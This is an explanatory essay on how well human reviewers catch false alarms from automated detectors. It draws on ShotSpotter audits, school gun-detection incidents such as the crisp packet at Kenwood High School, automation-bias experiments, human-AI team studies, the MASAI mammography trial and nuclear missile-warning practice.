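A learned classifier labels the sound, and then a reviewer at the company confirms or changes the label. The New York City Comptroller's 2024 *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* describes the evidence available to the reviewer: the audio, the shape of the sound wave, the number of microphones that detected the sound, how well their pulses align, and the direction of the sound. The company aims to finish each review in under 60 seconds. In June 2023, alerts reached the New York police an average of 43 seconds after the sound.

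The reviewers dismiss most detections, which spares the police many false alarms. They may also have information that the classifier lacks, such as the date, which matters on Independence Day. But everything on the reviewer's screen comes from the same sound that the classifier analyzed, so a firework that sounds like a gunshot on the recording can mislead both the reviewer and the classifier.

### How many alerts police confirm

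Chicago's inspectors examined the 50,176 alerts that ShotSpotter's reviewers passed on and police answered between January 2020 and May 2021, about 97 a day. They counted an alert as confirmed if police recorded a crime that probably involved a gun, including illegal possession. Police recorded such a crime after 4,556 alerts, or 9.1%. The share is 10.9% if the 8,346 alerts with no recorded outcome are excluded.

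If reviewers mistook many fireworks for gunfire, the share would probably fall around Independence Day. In July 2020 it was 10.5%, above the average for the whole period, but in June it was only 8.1%. Shootings also vary with the season, so these monthly figures are weak evidence either way.

New York's auditors used a broader definition of a confirmed shooting. They counted an alert as confirmed if police found a firearm, ballistic evidence, video, an eyewitness or a victim, if police made an immediate arrest, or if someone called 911 to report a shooting. By this definition, 20% of alerts were confirmed in July 2022, 17% in September 2022 and between 8% and 13% in each month from January to June 2023.

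The auditors also broke down the 940 alerts from June 2023. Police confirmed 122 as shootings and showed 47 to be unfounded, for example because the noise came from firecrackers. They could not confirm the other 771. Officers spent 427 hours on the 818 alerts that did not lead to a confirmed shooting.

Later reviews in smaller cities had similar results. According to CityView, police in Fayetteville, North Carolina, confirmed gunfire after fewer than a quarter of the alerts that came without a 911 call. Burdelski (2025) reports in *ShotSpotter hastens police response but has little impact on arrests, audit finds* that an audit by Pittsburgh's controller found that ShotSpotter had helped police respond faster but had not led to a surge in arrests. Fewer than 1% of Pittsburgh's alerts led to an arrest, but that figure is a poor measure of the classifier's accuracy because a shooter can leave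 before the police arrive.

Frequent alerts can also influence officers who are not responding to one. Chicago's inspectors found that some officers cited the general number of alerts in the area to explain why they had stopped someone. If many of those alerts were false, the same errors also helped justify stopping people who were nowhere near the sounds that caused them.

### A target that false alarms help to meet

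ShotSpotter's New York contract judges its performance by the formula

score = published alerts / (published alerts + missed shootings + wrongly dismissed shootings),

and requires a score of at least 90%. A published alert is one that the reviewer sends to the police. The formula does not distinguish true alerts from false ones, so every false alarm raises the score.

Manhattan, where ShotSpotter most often fell short of the target, shows the effect. In 2022, the company published 1,518 alerts there. Police reported another 156 shootings that the system had not detected and 57 that the software or a reviewer had dismissed as something else. The formula gives a score of 88% for the year, and another 399 false alarms would have raised it to 90%.

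A better measure of sensitivity would include only confirmed shootings. If police confirmed 20% of the Manhattan alerts, the highest citywide share in any sampled month, the system detected about 304 of 517 confirmed shootings, or 59%. This figure still leaves out shootings that nobody reported. The University of Michigan's *ShotSpotter Fails on Its Own Claims* (2026), a critical briefing on Detroit, says that there is no estimate of the true number of gunshots in the areas ShotSpotter monitors there.

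### True, false or merely unconfirmed

SoundThinking claims a much higher accuracy than the audits seem to imply. In 2021 it gave a figure of 97%, according to Campus Safety's *Accuracy of ShotSpotter Gunshot Detection in Question* (2021). It said the New York auditors had used the wrong metrics, as Smart Cities Dive reports. It argues that an alert without physical evidence is not necessarily false, because a revolver doesn't eject cartridge cases, bullets can land far away, and witnesses may not want to talk to the police. The New York police made a similar argument and added that later investigation may confirm a shooting, but they do not record such confirmations.

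The argument is sound. Deborah Witzburg, who led the Chicago review, herself said the review was "not about technological accuracy" (quoted by EFF, a digital rights group, 2021). But the argument doesn't show that the unconfirmed alerts were real. The positive predictive value in June 2023 was 13% if only the confirmed alerts were real, and 95% if only the unfounded ones were false.

Where the truth lies between these figures depends mostly on how often police find evidence when someone really has fired a gun. Call this share c. If police never confirm a false alert, then

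positive predictive value = share of alerts confirmed / c.

With 13% of alerts confirmed, the result changes greatly with c:

| Share of real shootings after which police find evidence (c) | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|
| 13% | 100% |
| 20% | 65% |
| 50% | 26% |
| 80% | 16% |

Police can also confirm a false alert. Under New York's definition, a 911 call is enough to confirm a shooting, but the caller may have heard the same firework as the microphones. Someone had called 911 about 89 of the 122 confirmed shootings in June 2023, and the published figures do not show how many of those 89 also had other evidence. A call is still more independent than a second microphone, because the caller may have seen a gun or a person running away.

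ShotSpotter may also reduce 911 calls about gunfire. The Chicago report cites a 2020 study by Dennis Mares and Emily Blackburn, who found that these calls fell by about 30% in St Louis after the city installed the system. If residents stop calling because they assume the microphones have detected the shots, police lose a second source of evidence.

Comparing police responses to alerts and to 911 calls would help estimate c. If officers rarely found evidence even when callers had seen someone shoot, a low confirmation rate for alerts would be weak evidence that the microphones were wrong. Researchers at Duke University could not make this comparison in Fayetteville because the city's data did not record whether officers had confirmed the gunfire that callers reported (Wilson Center for Science and Justice, 2025).

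A city could also choose alerts at random and search those places far more thoroughly than usual, in daylight and with metal detectors. It would have to search similar places without an alert as well, since old cartridge cases may be present in both. To measure the correlation between the classifier's and the reviewers' false alarms directly, the company could slip recordings of known gunshots and known fireworks into the reviewers' normal work, then count how often the classifier and the reviewer each labeled a firework as a gunshot, and how often both did.

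### A crisp packet at Kenwood High School

Gun detection in schools relies on cameras alone. The human check matters even more here because no other type of sensor can show that an object only looks like a gun. Omnilert's software searches footage from a school's existing cameras for objects that resemble guns. Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, describes two human checks. Omnilert's staff review each image that exceeds a threshold, and school officials then decide whether to involve the police.

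On the evening of 20 October 2025, Omnilert's gun detection software flagged 16-year-old Taki Allen as possibly holding a gun while he was eating crisps with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Omnilert said that the image closely resembled a gun, and that the company had verified the image and forwarded it to the district within seconds, according to CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*.

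Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives a timeline of the incident. The alert went out at 7:04 p.m. By 7:06, two of the district's safety managers and a school safety official who works with the county police had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17, the principal reported the alert to the police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct because it was after school hours. The first officer arrived at 7:23. Police pointed guns at Allen, made him kneel and handcuffed him before finding that he was unarmed. In November 2026, he and three other students sued Omnilert, the county, school officials and police officers.

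Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated and concluded, according to The Baltimore Banner, that the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, with an object extending slightly beyond his fingers near his hip, rather than to the packet alone. The office found no racial bias, on the grounds that the software analyzes objects and doesn't use race. Allen is Black, and his grandfather still believes that race played a part. Software that doesn't use race can still make errors more often for some groups than for others, and only a comparison of false-alarm rates could show whether this software does.

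### Reviewers who see what the machine saw

The first human check at Kenwood failed because Omnilert's reviewer accepted the classifier's mistake. A similar failure occurred in December 2025 at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, which uses ZeroEyes. ZeroEyes trained its classifier on images of more than 100 types of firearm, and its analysts must confirm each detection before they notify a school or the police. According to Jacobs in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet*, the software flagged a student's clarinet as a gun, the human check did not stop the alarm, and the school went into lockdown.

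The principal later asked parents to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon. If the student was holding the clarinet like a rifle, the pose could have misled both the software and the analyst. Automation bias can contribute to such a mistake, but a reviewer without it could make the same mistake, because the image itself is misleading.

A second person does not always repeat the first one's mistake. The district's staff at Kenwood rejected an alert that Omnilert's reviewer had accepted. They took up to two minutes rather than seconds, and they may have known that students often wait outside the school after practice. The company's reviewers and the district's staff also face different consequences. If a company reviewer dismisses a real gun, people may die, but a reviewer who forwards an alert about a crisp packet can expect the district to catch the error.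 If reviewers think this way, adding a later check makes the earlier one less strict.

More information would make the human check more independent of the classifier. Omnilert says in a press release that it sends still images and a short video clip, which can show how an object moves or what someone does with it. A view from another camera or a call to an adult nearby would help more, because neither depends on the angle and lighting of the original image.

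The district's reviewers prevent far more police visits than the Kenwood case suggests. The Baltimore Banner reports that the district's staff have received thousands of alerts since 2023, and that fewer than 1% required a call to the police. The system monitors between 7,000 and 9,500 cameras, depending on the source. If 9,500 cameras each produced one false alert every two years, the district would have about 13 a day, and a system that alerted police automatically would send them to every one. In November 2026, according to Asianet Newsable, a fire detection system in a Chinese food court mistook a picture of flames for a fire and turned on the sprinklers. Reportedly, no person checked its alerts first.

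### A correct verdict that did not arrive

The police came to Kenwood even though the district's reviewers had made the right decision eleven minutes before the principal's call. The district sends alerts to other staff "for awareness" without waiting for the reviewers' decision, and sends any cancellation as a separate message. Fifteen people received the Kenwood alert, five from the school system and ten from the county police.

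The principal opened the alert in a text message, followed the link to the video and enlarged the image. The inspector general's office found that someone zooming in on a phone screen could easily miss the cancellation text. The principal also tried to contact the safety staff, but noticed the cancellation only after police had cleared the school grounds.

Police were supposed to come only if both Omnilert's staff and the district's safety office judged the threat to be real, but anyone who received the alert could also call the police directly. This worked like the rule in which any one detector can raise the alarm, so the safety office's cancellation could not stop a false alarm from reaching the police through a direct call.

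A district that sends enough messages will probably have such a failure eventually. Suppose, with invented figures, that a district cancels 3,000 alerts and that ten people receive each one. Even if recipients overlook a cancellation and call the police only once in 30,000 messages, the district should expect one unnecessary police response. Sending fewer messages reduces that risk even if recipients are no more careful.

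The alert also became more alarming as people passed it on. The software had flagged a possible gun for review, but the officers who drove to Kenwood were responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon". Some people connected with the county police already had access to the cancellation, because one had helped review the alert and ten others were on the recipient list, but the information did not reach the precinct in time. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports that the inspector general's office found that the district loses control over alert notifications once police are involved.

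The office recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, have everyone use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and train senior staff and police twice a year. An app could show the current status on the same screen as the image, so that anyone who enlarged the picture would also see that the reviewers had cancelled the alert. The district could also show alerts only to the reviewers until they reach a verdict. A police dispatcher could ask whether an alert is still active before telling officers that someone is armed.

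Barring principals from ever calling the police directly would be risky, because the reviewers may wrongly cancel an alert about a real gun. A principal who can see the student should still be able to call for help. The principal at Kenwood, however, was relying on the same image as the reviewers and did not have their verdict.

On 7 November 2025, less than three weeks after the Kenwood incident, another Omnilert alert led police to search Parkville High School, in the same district. They found no weapon, according to the AI Incident Database.

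### Guns that no camera shows

Human reviewers can't correct the software's misses, because they see only the images it flags. On 22 January 2025, a student at Antioch High School in Nashville killed a classmate and himself while the school's Omnilert system was running. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026) reports that the gun was never visible to the cameras the software was monitoring. Omnilert now advises schools to run the software on every suitable camera. Critics of the school's security told Undark that metal detectors would probably have found the gun, since they don't need a line of sight.

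Reviewers may also have very little time. In the Nashville attack, the student fired ten shots in 17 seconds. A check that takes one to two minutes, as Kenwood's did, could end after such an attack was over. Omnilert says its reviewers can verify an alert in as little as three seconds, but a person who looks at an image that briefly has little chance of noticing the classifier's mistake.

A school could lock its doors after the quick check, because unlocking them again does little harm, and wait for the slower one before telling police that someone has a gun. Alternatively, police could set out at once and turn back if the reviewers cancel the alert. This would save the most time in a real attack, but officers might arrive at a false alarm with their guns drawn unless cancellations were reliable.

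Schools have little evidence to help them choose between these options. Jacobs reports that ZeroEyes has released few figures on its accuracy or false alarms, and Undark found little or no empirical evidence that such systems have prevented a school shooting. Maryland is conducting a two-year study of weapon detection in its 24 school districts, with a final report due by 1 December 2026. According to the Maryland Center for School Safety's *MCSS Interim Report 2025* (2025), state law keeps the information the study collects out of the public record, so other districts may see its recommendations without the error rates behind them.

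## Experiments on people who check automated alarms

Schools and police forces rarely record enough to show how well their reviewers catch false alarms. In an experiment, researchers plant the false alarms themselves, so they can measure how often people accept a machine's mistake, and sometimes how often people make the same mistake without the machine.

### The arithmetic of a second check

When a person must confirm each alarm, that person acts as a second detector, and an alarm goes out only if both detectors agree. Suppose a system raises 100 false alarms a day and the reviewer wrongly passes 5% of them, so that five a day reach the people who respond. If the 5% comes from a test on ordinary recordings, it may be far too low, because recordings that trigger false alarms are unusual. If most of them also fool people, the reviewer might pass 30%, and 30 a day would get through.

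A weak correlation is enough to cause this. Suppose the machine raises a false alarm in 1% of quiet windows, and the reviewer would wrongly report an event in 5% of all quiet windows but in 30% of those the machine flags. The correlation between their false alarms is then only about 0.12.

If the machine also raises one true alarm a day, and the reviewer confirms 95% of true alarms, the check increases the positive predictive value from 1% to 16% in the first case but only to 3% in the second. The reviewer's errors can overlap less with the machine's when the reviewer has evidence that the machine lacks. The reviewer who mistook a crisp packet for a gun saw little more than the classifier did, whereas Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who doubted a missile warning in 1983, also considered how a real attack would probably begin.

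A reviewer who checks only the machine's alarms cannot catch the events it missed. If the machine detects 90 of 100 real events and the reviewer confirms 95% of those alarms, together they detect 85 or 86, even if the reviewer would have recognised all ten missed events.

### The best threshold for the pair

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, showed that the threshold engineers usually choose, which gives the machine the best balance of detections and false alarms, is not the best one for the machine and a person together. In their model, the two monitor separate noisy channels whose noise is partly correlated, and the person examines the data after the machine raises an alarm. The pair's performance depends heavily on how well the machine's threshold suits the way the person works.

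An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose 100 real events happen in a month, and missing one is as bad as 15 false alarms. The total harm from a threshold is 15 times the number of misses plus the number of false alarms. A careful reviewer rejects 90% of the false alarms and 2% of the true alarms.

| Machine's threshold | Events detected by the machine | False alarms from the machine | Cost without a reviewer | Cost with a careful reviewer |
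|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80 | 100 | 400 | 334 |
| Medium | 90 | 300 | 450 | 207 |
| Low | 97 | 1,000 | 1,045 | 174 |

The high threshold is best when the machine works alone, but the low one is best with a careful reviewer, who removes most of the additional false alarms. However, the low threshold also gives the reviewer 1,097 alarms a month instead of 180. If that workload makes the reviewer reject 20% of true alarms instead of 2%, the cost rises to 436, and the medium threshold becomes the best choice. Sorkin and Woods therefore recommend considering the operator's workload when setting the machine's threshold.

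An alarm should lower the amount of evidence a reviewer needs to decide that an event is real, because an event is more likely after an alarm than without one. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) describes earlier research suggesting that people adjust this threshold in the right direction but by too little. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* notes that people tend to disregard imperfect aids even when the advice might help.

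People can also make the opposite mistake. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) analyses "correlation neglect", in which a person treats a machine's advice as independent of what they already know, although both rest partly on the same evidence. Suppose one case in 1,000 is real, and the machine and the reviewer both have the 1% error rates used in the first section. If both report an event, a reviewer who assumes their errors are independent will put the chance that it is real at 91%. If the errors actually have a correlation of 0.1, the chance is 47%.

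### Automation bias in simulated flight

The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues tested how people use an imperfect computer aid in a simple flight simulation, an experiment she describes in *Automation*, a report to NASA. For just over an hour, 80 students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press a button in response to 100 events. Half the students had an aid that announced events and told them what to do, but it failed to announce six events and gave false instructions on six other occasions.

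Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six false instructions (65%), although the experimenters had told them that the gauges were always right and the aid was sometimes wrong.

The aid still raised their score from 83.7 correct responses out of 100 to 88.7. But more than half of their remaining mistakes came on the 12 occasions when the aid was wrong. Using the aid made their errors much more likely to coincide with its own.

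Excessive trust in the aid does not fully explain this, because the students estimated that it was right about 82% of the time, and it was actually right 94% of the time. Those who thought it gave more false instructions followed fewer of them. The students who followed the most tended to agree that the aid had let them "off-load responsibility".

A second experiment tested possible remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. On average they missed 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six false instructions. Adding a second person did not significantly change either figure. If two people had each missed 31% of the unannounced events independently, only about 10% of the events would have been missed by both. However, the second person was also solving multiplication problems, to imitate a co-pilot's other duties.

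Telling students that they must verify every instruction did not help significantly, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. Students whose training explained automation bias followed 2.59 false instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after normal training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

Skitka then asked 70 students which of two aircraft engines they would shut down if the computer indicated a fault in one and the gauges indicated a fault in the other. This time she stated how reliable each source was. The students usually chose the more reliable source and had no general preference for the computer. That suggests the students in the simulator had not looked at the gauges, rather than looked and disbelieved them. If so, showing the conflicting evidence beside the alarm should work better than telling people to look for it.

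Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that nearly all the pilots in one simulation shut down an engine after a false fire message. The researchers had reminded them of five other signs of an engine fire, and the pilots said afterwards that the message alone was not enough. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors, but the researchers' attempts to make pilots accountable had no significant effect. Pilots also tended to "remember" expected signs that had not been there, so reviewers' later accounts of why they accepted an alarm may be unreliable.

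### How false alarms change the next response

Shlomo Breznitz, an Israeli psychologist, studied how a false alarm changes people's response to the next one. In experiments described in his 1984 book *Cry Wolf*, he told volunteers to expect an electric shock, cancelled it, and later announced another. Their physical signs of fear were weaker the second time. He measured fear rather than action, and someone who feels calmer may still act on an alarm.

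*Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, distinguishes compliance, the tendency to act when an alert sounds, from reliance, the tendency not to act when there is no alert. In principle, compliance should depend on the positive predictive value of the alerts. Reliance should depend on the negative predictive value, which is the share of periods without an alert in which nothing happened.

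Compliance and reliance are not fully independent. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) found in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* that false alarms reduced both, while misses reduced only reliance. In other experiments, misses also reduced compliance slightly.

False alarms may do more damage than misses partly because people notice them more easily. In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors in a simulated drone collision avoidance task*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) gave 68 people an imperfect aid that warned of drone collisions, and made its false alarms and misses equally noticeable. Both kinds of error then reduced trust by similar amounts, but compliance was lower when the aid tended to raise false alarms, and reliance was lower when it tended to miss collisions.

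Outside the laboratory, a reviewer sees every false alarm but may never find out about a miss. Reviewers can therefore learn from experience to distrust the alarms, while having little reason to doubt the machine when it is silent.

Ignoring an alarm can also be reasonable. Responding is worthwhile on average only if

positive predictive value × loss prevented > (1 − positive predictive value) × cost of an unneeded response.

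If 10% of alarms are true, responding is worthwhile only if it prevents a loss more than nine times as large as the loss it causes. If 1% are true, the loss prevented has to be more than 99 times as large. A nurse who leaves a patient who needs help to check a monitor that is nearly always wrong may be making a mistake. Removing false alarms would change that, but telling nurses to take every alarm seriously would not.

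### How different the errors have to be

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, measured how far people and classifiers make the same mistakes. They distorted 1,200 photographs by four amounts to get 4,800 images. Five types of neural network and 145 people sorted the images into 16 categories, such as "bear" or "oven". The people did not see the networks' answers, and they rated their confidence as low, medium or high. A statistical model then combined the answers from two people, two networks, or one of each.

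The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, compared with about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. These correlations are between hidden continuous scores behind the answers, so they cannot be used in the first section's formula for joint false alarms.

The paper's own formula shows what such correlations are worth. Let h and m be the strengths of the person and the network, meaning how far each separates the right category from the wrong ones relative to the noise in its scores. The best combination of the two has the strength

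√((h² + m² − 2ρhm) / (1 − ρ²)).

If the person and the network are equally strong, the pair is 20% stronger than either alone when ρ = 0.4 and 8% stronger when ρ = 0.7. If they are unequal, the pair is no stronger than its stronger member when ρ equals the weaker strength divided by the stronger. A person half as strong as the network therefore adds nothing when ρ = 0.5, and less than 1% when ρ = 0.4. In theory a higher correlation would help again, because the weaker member's scores could then cancel noise in the stronger one's, but this requires knowing the correlation precisely.

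Steyvers and colleagues used a harder test, in which a person paired with a network had to beat both a pair of people and a pair of networks. If the correlation is 0.4 in the mixed pair and 0.7 in the other two, the formula implies that the weaker member of the mixed pair must be at least about 79% as strong as the stronger one to pass. The experiments also showed gains only within a fairly narrow range of differences in accuracy.

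Confidence ratings made the combination more accurate. On the most distorted images, a person paired with a network was right 63.6% of the time when the model used only their two answers, and 68.6% when it also used the person's confidence. Adding the network's confidence and a correction for each side's typical mistakes raised this to 74.8%. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) gives the same two conditions for a successful team: members must be more confident when they are more likely to be right, and they must make different errors. An alarm screen with only "confirm" and "dismiss" buttons does not record the reviewer's confidence.

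### When the person has the last word

In most alarm systems a person, rather than a statistical model, combines the two verdicts. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

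People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations on average, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23. When the task was to choose between fixed options, as it is when people judge an alarm, they did worse than the better one by 0.27. In tasks such as writing, they did better than it by 0.19, although that difference could be due to chance.

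The result depended most on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination outperformed both by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better, but adding a person worsened performance by 0.54 standard deviations when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI.

They illustrate this with an earlier study that used the same design for different tasks. In recognising birds, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 81%, and people with the AI 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the figures were 73%, 55% and 69%. If people and the AI made errors independently, people settled about 86% of their disagreements with the AI correctly for birds, but only about 60% for hotel reviews, where always siding with the AI would have settled 69% correctly.

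Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average. Only three of the experiments divided the work in advance, so that people and AI each did the part they were better at. These three showed a gain on average, but with so few experiments it could easily be due to chance.

These averages are a rough guide to alarms because the results varied widely and many of the experiments measured only overall accuracy, which is a poor measure of performance on rare events. Vaccaro and colleagues add that a person may be worth including even when the AI is more accurate on average, if the person prevents a few very serious errors.

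### A trial with more than 100,000 women

The Swedish MASAI trial tested radiologists working with AI software in routine breast cancer screening. Normally, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial's AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The software also marked suspicious areas for them.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main results for 105,934 women randomly assigned to AI-supported screening or standard double reading in 2021 and 2022. An interval cancer is one that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard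 group. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial met its goal of showing that AI support was no more than 20% worse.

Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. In earlier results from the trial, AI reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44% and increased the number of cancers detected by 29% (ICT&health, *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers*, 2026).

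The published rates imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, a difference of 1.4, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the increase in sensitivity therefore came from finding more cancers at screening, not from a fall in the cancers that appeared later. Some of the additional cancers might have appeared after the two years, and others might never have caused harm. However, the AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large or advanced ones (38 against 48).

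MASAI does not contradict the meta-analysis. It compared radiologists who used AI with radiologists who did not, and Vaccaro and colleagues also found that AI usually helps people. The trial had no AI-only group, so its results can't show how much the radiologists added to the software.

The trial also differs from alarm review in two ways that favour the human check. At least one radiologist read every mammogram and could find a cancer that the software had rated as low risk. Cancer was fairly common, at about seven cases per 1,000 women. A radiologist who reads 100 mammograms a day would see a cancer every day or two, whereas someone who reviews school gun alerts may go months without seeing a real attack.

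### Confirm, veto, audit or automate

An organisation can require a person to confirm each alarm, let a person veto it within a time limit, have a person audit alarms afterwards, or automate the response completely. No experiment seems to have compared all four, so a comparison has to combine arithmetic with studies of parts of the task.

Confirmation and veto differ only in what happens to an alarm that nobody judges in time. Confirmation blocks it, and a veto system lets it through. Suppose the reviewer wrongly passes 30% of the false alarms and wrongly rejects 5% of the true ones:

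| Arrangement | False alarms acted on, out of 100 | True alarms acted on, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation, or an audit afterwards | 100 | 100 |
| Confirmation or veto, every alarm judged in time | 30 | 95 |
| Confirmation, 60% judged in time | 18 | 57 |
| Veto, 60% judged in time | 58 | 97 |

In earthquake warning and emergency braking, a human reviewer has too little time to judge an alarm. Requiring the reviewer's confirmation would therefore block every warning, and giving the reviewer a veto would have the same effect as full automation.

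A large number of alarms causes the same problem more slowly, especially if they arrive together. Suppose a review takes one minute, and all 24 sites in the first section's example raise a false alarm at once. If alarms go out unless vetoed within two minutes, one reviewer can stop at most two, and the other 22 go out. If alarms must instead be confirmed before they go out, a true alarm that arrives just after the false ones waits 24 minutes for its review to begin. Software could group alarms that arrive together and let the reviewer reject them all at once, at the risk of rejecting a true alarm among them.

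People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. In a study published in 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for particular objects. Participants missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30% when one image in 100 did. An alarm reviewer is in a similar position if 1% of alarms are true. Airport security services counter this by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage, which makes targets less rare and lets the services measure how many their staff miss.

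An audit comes too late to stop a false alarm, but it can reveal repeated faults. Unlike the other human checks, it can also include periods without an alarm, so it can find missed events. Finding them by random sampling is slow. If one window in 100,000 contains an event and the machine misses 10% of events, there is one miss per million windows. An auditor who checks 1,000 random windows a day would need almost three years, on average, to find one. Checking windows that scored just below the threshold should be faster, but it won't find events that barely changed the score.

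Full automation avoids delay and automation bias. The meta-analysis also suggests it will often be more accurate when the machine is better than the reviewer. But it removes the chance that someone with other evidence will recognise a fault the machine cannot detect, such as the broken communications link behind the false earthquake in Nevada.

### Hiding the machine's verdict

A reviewer who judges a case before seeing the AI's output can't copy it. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested this order in 2022 with veterinary radiologists. Those who had to record their own judgement first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. Hiding the output can therefore preserve a person's independence without making the final decision more accurate. It may also deprive them of some of the AI's help. The MASAI radiologists found more cancers when they could see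 the software's marks, although the trial didn't separate the effect of the marks from that of the risk scores.

People who review only alarms know that the machine has flagged every case they see, so its verdict is hard to hide from them. An organisation could mix in an equal number of unflagged cases, but this would double the work. It would take less work to withhold the machine's score, and any box it has drawn around a suspected gun, until the reviewer has answered.

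Hiding the verdict also has no effect on mistakes caused by the evidence, such as a recording of a firework that sounds like a gunshot. To find out how many of the 30 wrongly passed alarms in the first example come from automation bias, an organisation could show the same false alarms to some reviewers with the verdict and to other reviewers without it, mixed in with unflagged cases. If both groups pass about 30%, the reviewers need different evidence.

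## Missile warning and the rule of two kinds of sensor

A reviewer who has only the machine's data can easily repeat its mistake. The United States tries to avoid this in its nuclear warning system by using two physically different kinds of sensor, infrared satellites and ground radars, to look for an attack. Military planners call this practice "dual phenomenology". It hasn't prevented false alarms, but it has given officers a way to recognise them. The warning systems in the three cases below used rules that programmers had written, not learned classifiers.

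### Heat first, then an echo

A missile's engine gives off intense heat, which satellites can detect shortly after launch. Minutes later, the missile or its warhead rises above the horizon of a ground radar, which tracks it by its echo. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, calls this combination of sensors a critical feature of the system's design and an important check on ambiguous data.

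The two kinds of sensor tend to make different mistakes. Reflected sunlight can look like a rocket engine to an infrared sensor, but it returns no radar echo. Radars have their own false alarms. In 1960 one in Greenland picked up echoes from the Moon, which led to a report of a missile attack, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents. In October 1979 a radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, falsely identified an old rocket body as a submarine-launched missile. Neither the Moon nor an old rocket body has a burning engine for an infrared satellite to detect.

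Ambiguous detections were common. Hart and Goldwater report that in 1979 and the first half of 1980, officers at the main command posts held 147 conferences about detections that might threaten North America, about one every four days. In that period they held only four "threat assessment conferences", the next step, which brings in more senior people such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They had never convened the final type, which includes the president.

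Suppose, using invented numbers, that each kind of sensor shows a convincing false attack once a year, for ten minutes. A year contains 52,560 ten-minute windows, so if the errors are independent, both kinds will show a false attack in the same window about once in 52,560 years. If one in a hundred false attacks has a cause that affects both displays, both will show a false attack together about once a century.

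Confirmation takes time. The National Security Archive reports that satellites could give 25 to 30 minutes of warning of a Soviet attack with land-based missiles, and radars about 15. Waiting for the radars therefore took up 10 to 15 minutes, roughly half the available time. Missiles from submarines near the coast left much less time. The radars used to detect them in the 1960s gave three to seven minutes of warning.

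Low-flying missiles leave less time still, because the Earth's curvature hides them from a ground radar for longer. If we ignore the bending of radar waves, a radar can see an object at a height of 1,000 km from about 3,400 km away, but an object at 50 km from only about 800 km. At 5 km per second, the higher object would reach the radar about 11 minutes after coming into view, and the lower one in less than three. The Mitchell Institute (2022), a US research organisation specialising in air and space power, warns that China and Russia are introducing hypersonic missiles that US ground radars cannot track in time to give warning, as well as weapons that could disable warning satellites. A rule that requires both kinds of sensor gives an attacker a reason to disable one of them.

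The US military requires more certainty for some missile warnings than for others. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 "Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations"*, examines a 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the country's nuclear forces. The instruction puts speed first and accepts more false reports for short-range missiles aimed at troops overseas, but requires warnings of an attack on North America to be unambiguous. The same satellites are used for both, so a fault in them could affect both kinds of warning.

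### November 1979: one scenario on several screens

On 9 November 1979, warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching North America, according to the National Security Archive. The attack appeared at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the US and Canadian headquarters inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. It also appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the US nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. Wright (2015) explains in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that a local fault seemed unlikely because all three sites showed the attack.

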